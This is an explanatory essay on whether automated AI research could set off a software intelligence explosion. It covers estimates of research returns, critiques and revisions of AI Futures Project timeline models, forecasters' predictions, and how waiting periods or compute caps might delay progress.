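Faster research shortens timelines only if it soon produces AI with the abilities that earlier systems lacked. That depends on whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research, and on whether better AI software brings those abilities.

The fastest route would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

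### Returns to research effort

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Researchers at Forethought, a think tank, capture the balance between these effects in one number:

*r* = number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles

Cumulative effort means all the work ever done in the field. An improvement that makes models smarter instead of cheaper counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

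To double software efficiency once, a field has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, the last doubling of the software also doubled the workforce, which halves the time:

time for one doubling / time for the doubling before = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times the work, and twice the workforce finishes it in 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.7 it takes 2.69 times the work and 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month:

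| *r* | Work, compared with the last doubling | Time, compared with the last doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population growth as an example of *r* above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people also meant more ideas for growing food.

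If *r* stayed at 1.2, the ever-shorter doublings would add up to infinite progress in about nine months. But *r* has to fall as software approaches its limits. If *r* fell steadily from 1.2 to zero, it would drop below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress would then slow.

Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with *r* = 0.7, in which the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in the first year, an improvement they very roughly compare to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. Software would improve much more slowly after that.

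### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The 90% range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson guess that *r* is between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if people do nothing to prevent it.

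Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields smarter models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
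| Researchers no longer get ever-larger computers to find new ideas for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. The final figure is close to 1 only because the upward adjustments, which nearly triple the estimate, happen to be almost as large as the downward ones. Each adjustment is partly guesswork, so a small change to any of them could put the result on the other side of 1.

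*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that both the data and the model are weak. Counting papers on language models, for instance, leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that the transformer took from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also estimate *r* from OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power, and get about 0.96. But this estimate treats labour and computing power as one input, and in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. When they give labour a weight of one-third, all their estimates fall to a third of their original size, below 1.

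To account for the same problem, Davidson and Houlden cut *r* only from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as frontier training runs, and that companies can't run more of those than they used to, even with more chips. If they had cut *r* to a third of its value at that step and kept their other adjustments in proportion, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. How much research depends on experiment compute is unresolved, and the answer is enough to determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

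Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to present-day research, in which people still take part. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so doubling efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. Doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point. Their estimate of the actual gain was lower, but it covers a period before AI did most of the research work.

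In 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated about a 50% chance that progress from software alone would accelerate. Even after METR's report, Davidson thought it "could go either way".

### How far an explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research. They found about a 60% chance that software improvements would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress means the amount made in a year at recent rates, and the simulation assumes that the company gets no more chips.

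The simulation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work and share a fixed number of chips. With its central values, doubling the AI workforce speeds up research by only about 23%. Each doubling of the software then takes 0.97 times as long as the last at *r* = 1.2, and 1.09 times as long at *r* = 0.7. Starting from a one-month doubling, ten doublings would take about nine months at *r* = 1.2 and 15 months at *r* = 0.7, a much smaller difference than in the simple formula. Over the first year, the initial speed-up from automation would therefore matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range for that speed-up is 2 to 32 times the old rate of software progress.

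The other large unknown is how much better software can get. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the first fully automated researchers would be a million to 10 quadrillion times less efficient than the best possible software. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that even this range was too narrow, and that widening it would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

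Training time could also be an obstacle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers how long each AI system takes to build its successor. If that time stays fixed, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gain per generation. The time would have to shrink rapidly. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But the gains used to shorten runs couldn't also be used to improve models, so progress would accelerate less.

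An explosion could also stop early if AI is much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't improve would soon limit the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt".

### Faster progress without an explosion

Automation could still speed up progress substantially even if *r* were below 1. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates by how much, assuming that companies keep adding chips at a steady rate. Those chips would let the AI workforce grow faster than companies can hire people. Each software improvement would also add to the workforce, which would find further improvements.

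Suppose each 10% gain in software gives a company enough extra AI labour to find another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20%, so the feedback doubles the rate of progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. With Davidson's best guesses for growth in staff and chips, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast, and overall AI progress becomes a little over twice as fast. Under other plausible assumptions, overall progress becomes closer to three times as fast.

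A speed-up of that size is enough to shorten timelines, but an explosion would be a far larger change. Some of the speed-up may already have happened, since Davidson compares full automation with research done by people, and AI already speeds up their work.

### Abilities that research might not bring

These models measure how efficiently AI does research. Ord points out that they describe an explosion in efficiency or in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill similarly observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would hardly change the world.

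Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones it needs for other work. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so they could accelerate even if the broad ones didn't. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency adds 10 points to an AI's score on a test of running a shop, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed 20 points, however quickly the doublings came. But Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably also cover much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

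Benchmarks could overstate how widely AI capabilities are spreading. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that scores rise quickly once developers decide a new test is within reach and focus on it, so these gains don't mean general intelligence is rising as fast.

A lack of real-world data is one reason why AI's other abilities might lag behind its ability to do AI research. Much of what a nurse or a factory manager knows has never been written down, and automated AI researchers in a data centre can't deduce it. But they could look for ways for AI to learn from less experience. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to the age of about 30 takes roughly 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28. If they are right, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning,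 though estimates of how much the brain computes are very uncertain. A company could also put many copies of a model to work in hospitals and factories and train the next version on what they had all learned. It would first have to persuade hospitals and factories to let it do this, so the pace of this part of the process would depend on how quickly they adopted the AI.

Physical experiments are slow too, because the processes they test take time. Suppose a battery laboratory takes two weeks to design a test and analyse the results, and ten weeks to charge and discharge the batteries. An AI that did the design and analysis instantly would make the laboratory only 1.2 times as fast. If the AI also chose tests so well that the laboratory needed only a third as many, the project would go 3.6 times as fast. Simulations and parallel tests could save more time, though some processes can't be hurried.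 Skilled robots would help run the tests, but today's robots are slow and limited.

A more fundamental doubt is whether today's methods can produce general intelligence at all. Much AI research involves trying variations on known techniques and keeping whatever raises a score. AI might automate all of that and push current methods to their limit, yet the resulting systems might still be poor at learning unfamiliar jobs. Current models acquire most of their lasting skills in training, so even an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person might be unable to master something new until its next version is trained.

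One reply is that AI able to do everything AI researchers do now could also look for better methods of learning, since human researchers do that too. Even a system that fell short of general intelligence might help people find the missing idea. But of all the research abilities AI would need, the ability to find new methods of learning has the weakest evidence. AI has done best at research with a visible score, and a new way of learning might score worse than the old one in its first tests. If progress had to wait for such an idea, knowing that the efficiency of existing methods doubled every month wouldn't help much in predicting when the idea would come.

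### From capable AI to a changed economy

Whether AI is transformative depends on its effects in the world, and a system could be able to do most human work well before it is widely used. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Politics and regulation could also delay the use of AI that is technically ready.

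Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from using it throughout the economy, not from automating research, which is only a small part of all work. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett also doubt that a software intelligence explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient before it stopped.

In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the intelligence explosion but still expect AI to bring explosive economic growth, with output doubling every year or two. They disagree with the short-timelines argument about how AI will transform the world, and therefore about when.

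Supporters of the argument can accept that research is a small part of the economy, because they value automated research mainly for the more general AI it would produce. Erdil and Barnett's point is stronger if AI can learn other jobs only by doing them. Companies would then have to deploy AI widely to get the data, and revenue from customers would pay for the next round of chips and training. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their models but expect it to be slower than the research loop.

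Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests that many people who seem to agree about short timelines disagree about what comes afterwards. They expect what they call artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, but think it will take very long to transform the real world. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each calendar year.

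People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, with little visible change in physical technology. It would then develop, within months or even days, technologies that people would have needed centuries to invent. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also speed up its own development, but only once machines can do the physical work behind it, such as building chips and chip factories. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think automated science would make research modestly faster or just keep it from slowing down.

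The slow view can be right even if *r* is not above 1 for software. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip designs, and at about 90% if robots also build the chips, leaving aside any deliberate slowdown. They are more confident when hardware is included because research has historically yielded much better returns in chip technology than in software, and because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots.

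Cotra warns that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the wait between AGI and radical change look longer. One person might date AGI to 2028 because AI could then do most AI research, and another might date it to 2032 because AI could then run factories without people, even if both expect the same events in the same years.

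## What researchers and forecasters expect

Epoch AI and Forethought interviewed AI researchers in 2024. Epoch AI's two most optimistic interviewees expected agents to take five years to start writing and running experiments. Agents were doing this for many experiments by 2026, sooner than even those two had expected. Forethought's interviewees guessed that 900 times as much research labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If METR is right, Anthropic has already reached the bottom of that range with far less extra labour.

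Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also varied greatly with whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. By December 2025, a combination of prediction markets gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, while the most bullish people at Anthropic and OpenAI said 2027 or 2028. METR (2025) noted some progress in measuring AI's research abilities, but significant disagreement about what the measurements implied.

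The AI Futures Project concluded that most experts had not thought deeply about the question, and built its own models. It publishes its assumptions, so outsiders can see how it arrived at its forecast dates.

### From time horizons to dates

The project's first method requires guessing how long a time horizon AI would need before it could take over coding, and how fast time horizons will grow. AI 2027's forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work, while a co-author thought six weeks would be enough.

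The forecasters also disagreed with themselves about the shape of the curve. They gave roughly 40% to a constant doubling time and 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out the model's other adjustments, the time until AI reaches the required horizon is:

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
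|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |

The two forecasters' dates are more than two years apart on the constant curve but only about eight months apart on the accelerating curve, although one requirement is 80 times as long as the other.

### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model in 2025, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then whatever the starting horizon. Someone who ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

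The result thus depended heavily on the 10% figure. The model included no uncertainty about that figure, and titotal found no good evidence for it. One of the forecasters' reasons for expecting acceleration was that companies used to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it. But this counts against acceleration, because if the older models were finished well before their release dates, progress since then has been slower than those dates suggest.

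Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted some of the objections, agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and treated the 10% figure as uncertain in a revised model. He still disagreed with titotal about method, and titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the revised model.

Later results give a rough test of the two curves. Twenty months after the start, constant doubling gives a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% reliability, and the accelerating curve gives about 12. METR's best figure in November 2026 was 27 hours at 50% reliability, which would be about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% if the usual gap between the two measures still holds. That is closer to the constant curve, though METR had made its tasks harder in the meantime.

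### Later dates, then earlier ones

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, and that the other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, its forecasts moved later. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

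Two changes explain much of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After seeing METR's new test and newer models, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour. Reaching a horizon of three years of work takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The two changes shorten the forecast by about two years, mostly because of the faster doubling. So a few new data points on one benchmark, and one forecaster's impression of one model, can change this kind of forecast substantially.

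The AI Futures Project gave some weight to other evidence, including the rapid growth of Claude Code's revenue and the confidence of researchers at AI companies. It put little weight on the researchers' confidence, but reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that it was.

### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the project had a preferred method. Lifland and colleagues wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a guide to coding automation, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and titotal had shown how much this matters.

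The new method extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If this doubles at a steady rate:

months until the Automated Coder = *D* × log₂((*U*₂ − 1)/(*U*₁ − 1))

Here *U*₁ is uplift today, *U*₂ is the uplift at which AI would qualify as an Automated Coder, and *D* is the doubling time in months. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. AI would therefore qualify as an Automated Coder in May 2028.

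The target is easier to guess than a time horizon, but today's uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo considered figures from 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial of programmers, to 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey. The choice matters a great deal:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
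| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The doubling time also rests on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. They accept that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this bias would have to be growing to create such a steep trend. It may be growing, because people who use AI for more of their work have less recent experience of working without it. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

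The project also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have and worked out when AI would reach the corresponding score. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

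Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, which also drew on judgement outside the model, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are late partly because he adds time for unnoticed mistakes and limitations in the model. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, moving its median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also suspects that a shortage of training data will slow progress more than the model assumes. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60% because it seemed overconfident.

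### November 2026

In August, Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2030. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led him and all his colleagues to expect a more capable system at an earlier date. In their November update, they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace even the best human research team, would likely arrive in 2027.

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

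The update starts from METR's estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If the contributions add and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that by 2/1.2 = 1.67. If the contributions multiply, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

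This was unlikely under the AI Futures Model, which gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. The project could conclude that its model was wrong, that METR's estimate was too high, or both. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, in which case AI's share would be about 1.2.

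A forecaster who fully trusted the model should still have doubted METR's figure of 1.7. The model gave a 4% chance that the true figure was that high, which is odds of 24 to 1 against. If METR was ten times as likely to report what it did when the true figure was 1.7 or more as when it was lower, the odds would fall to 2.4 to 1 against, a probability of about 29%. Lifland and colleagues instead took the surprising result mainly as evidence that their model was wrong. That is reasonable for a model with so many guessed inputs, but it makes their new dates depend heavily on METR's central estimate.

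They checked those dates with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
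| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use the same company's figures. The automation levels come from Claude's own ratings, and the staff reports come from informal polls. Davidson's model also assumes the outcome people dispute most.

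The February 2027 date comes from running the model many times with different inputs and discarding every run that doesn't match METR's result. Even Kokotajlo's inputs rarely produced such a speed-up, so the surviving runs are unusual. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. TasteVal is consistent with that for short tasks with a visible score, but the tests in which models judge untested proposals are not. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They published the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

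The update also changed how events compare with the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 would be five months ahead of it. These figures are compatible because the August estimate averages many kinds of prediction, and the speed-up is only one of them.

Over 19 months, the two forecasters' medians moved later and then earlier again:

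| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

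Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a median that can move by more than two years in three months could move back about as far if METR's next assessment found a smaller speed-up.

### How far forecasters disagree

Others gave shorter timelines even before METR's report. In May 2026 Clark gave a chance of over 60% that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028, with a frontier model able to train its own successor. Clark put the chance for 2027 at only 30%, because research needs some creativity and AI had not yet shown it in a major way. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that today's methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new.

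METR's report led forecasters to revise their timelines. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but now expected it by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027. Cotra pointed out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

In mid-November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence, he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything. His estimate is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for the chance of a weaker milestone, AI that could automate all white-collar work, before 2028.

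Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and that they should have updated their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of work. He also warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

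Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, remains much more sceptical of a rapid intelligence explosion. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for a software intelligence explosion is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over the research.

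Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he had argued for a timeline of about 30 years to AI that could do everything people do remotely, so if the two milestones are comparable, his date is now roughly 15 years earlier. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that even 20% would justify serious planning.

These forecasts concern different events:

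| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its own successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 33% by November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
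| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Most of these people write about AI for a living, and several know one another and discuss the same reports. Their agreement that automated research could come soon is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that conclusion independently.

### Todd's scoring of past forecasts

A forecaster's record is some guide to how much to trust the next forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were generally the only group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

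Todd's own predictions were better than most but also underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025, he extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026 and projected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Models had already reached 94% by September 2026.

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. In December 2025, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were predicting artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. Mid-2027 was then 18 months away, so multiplying the wait by up to three gives a range from mid-2027 to mid-2030. The rule is doubtful for such a long forecast, because developing a new kind of ability can take much longer than raising a score on an existing test.

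The record also covers a single period of unusually fast progress. Anyone who predicted rapid change would have done well, whether or not their reasons were good, and the results provide little evidence about milestones that AI has not reached. Forecasters outside the companies did not all err in the same direction. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measurable predictions, while its authors now think the dates they gave in December 2025 were too late.

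### What a slowdown would change

Many of these forecasts leave out the possibility that companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes that companies don't slow down. A forecaster who expected a long international pause could accept all of those numbers and still have long timelines.

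On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use what they find when training starts.

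Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

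*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and gets similar results for superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn, so each starts contributing to its successor later. But the delay does not grow very long, because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

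Cutting the computing power for research would have a much larger effect than a wait before each new model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work, with independent auditors checking how they use them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That larger effect is what we should expect if faster researchers need chips to test their ideas.
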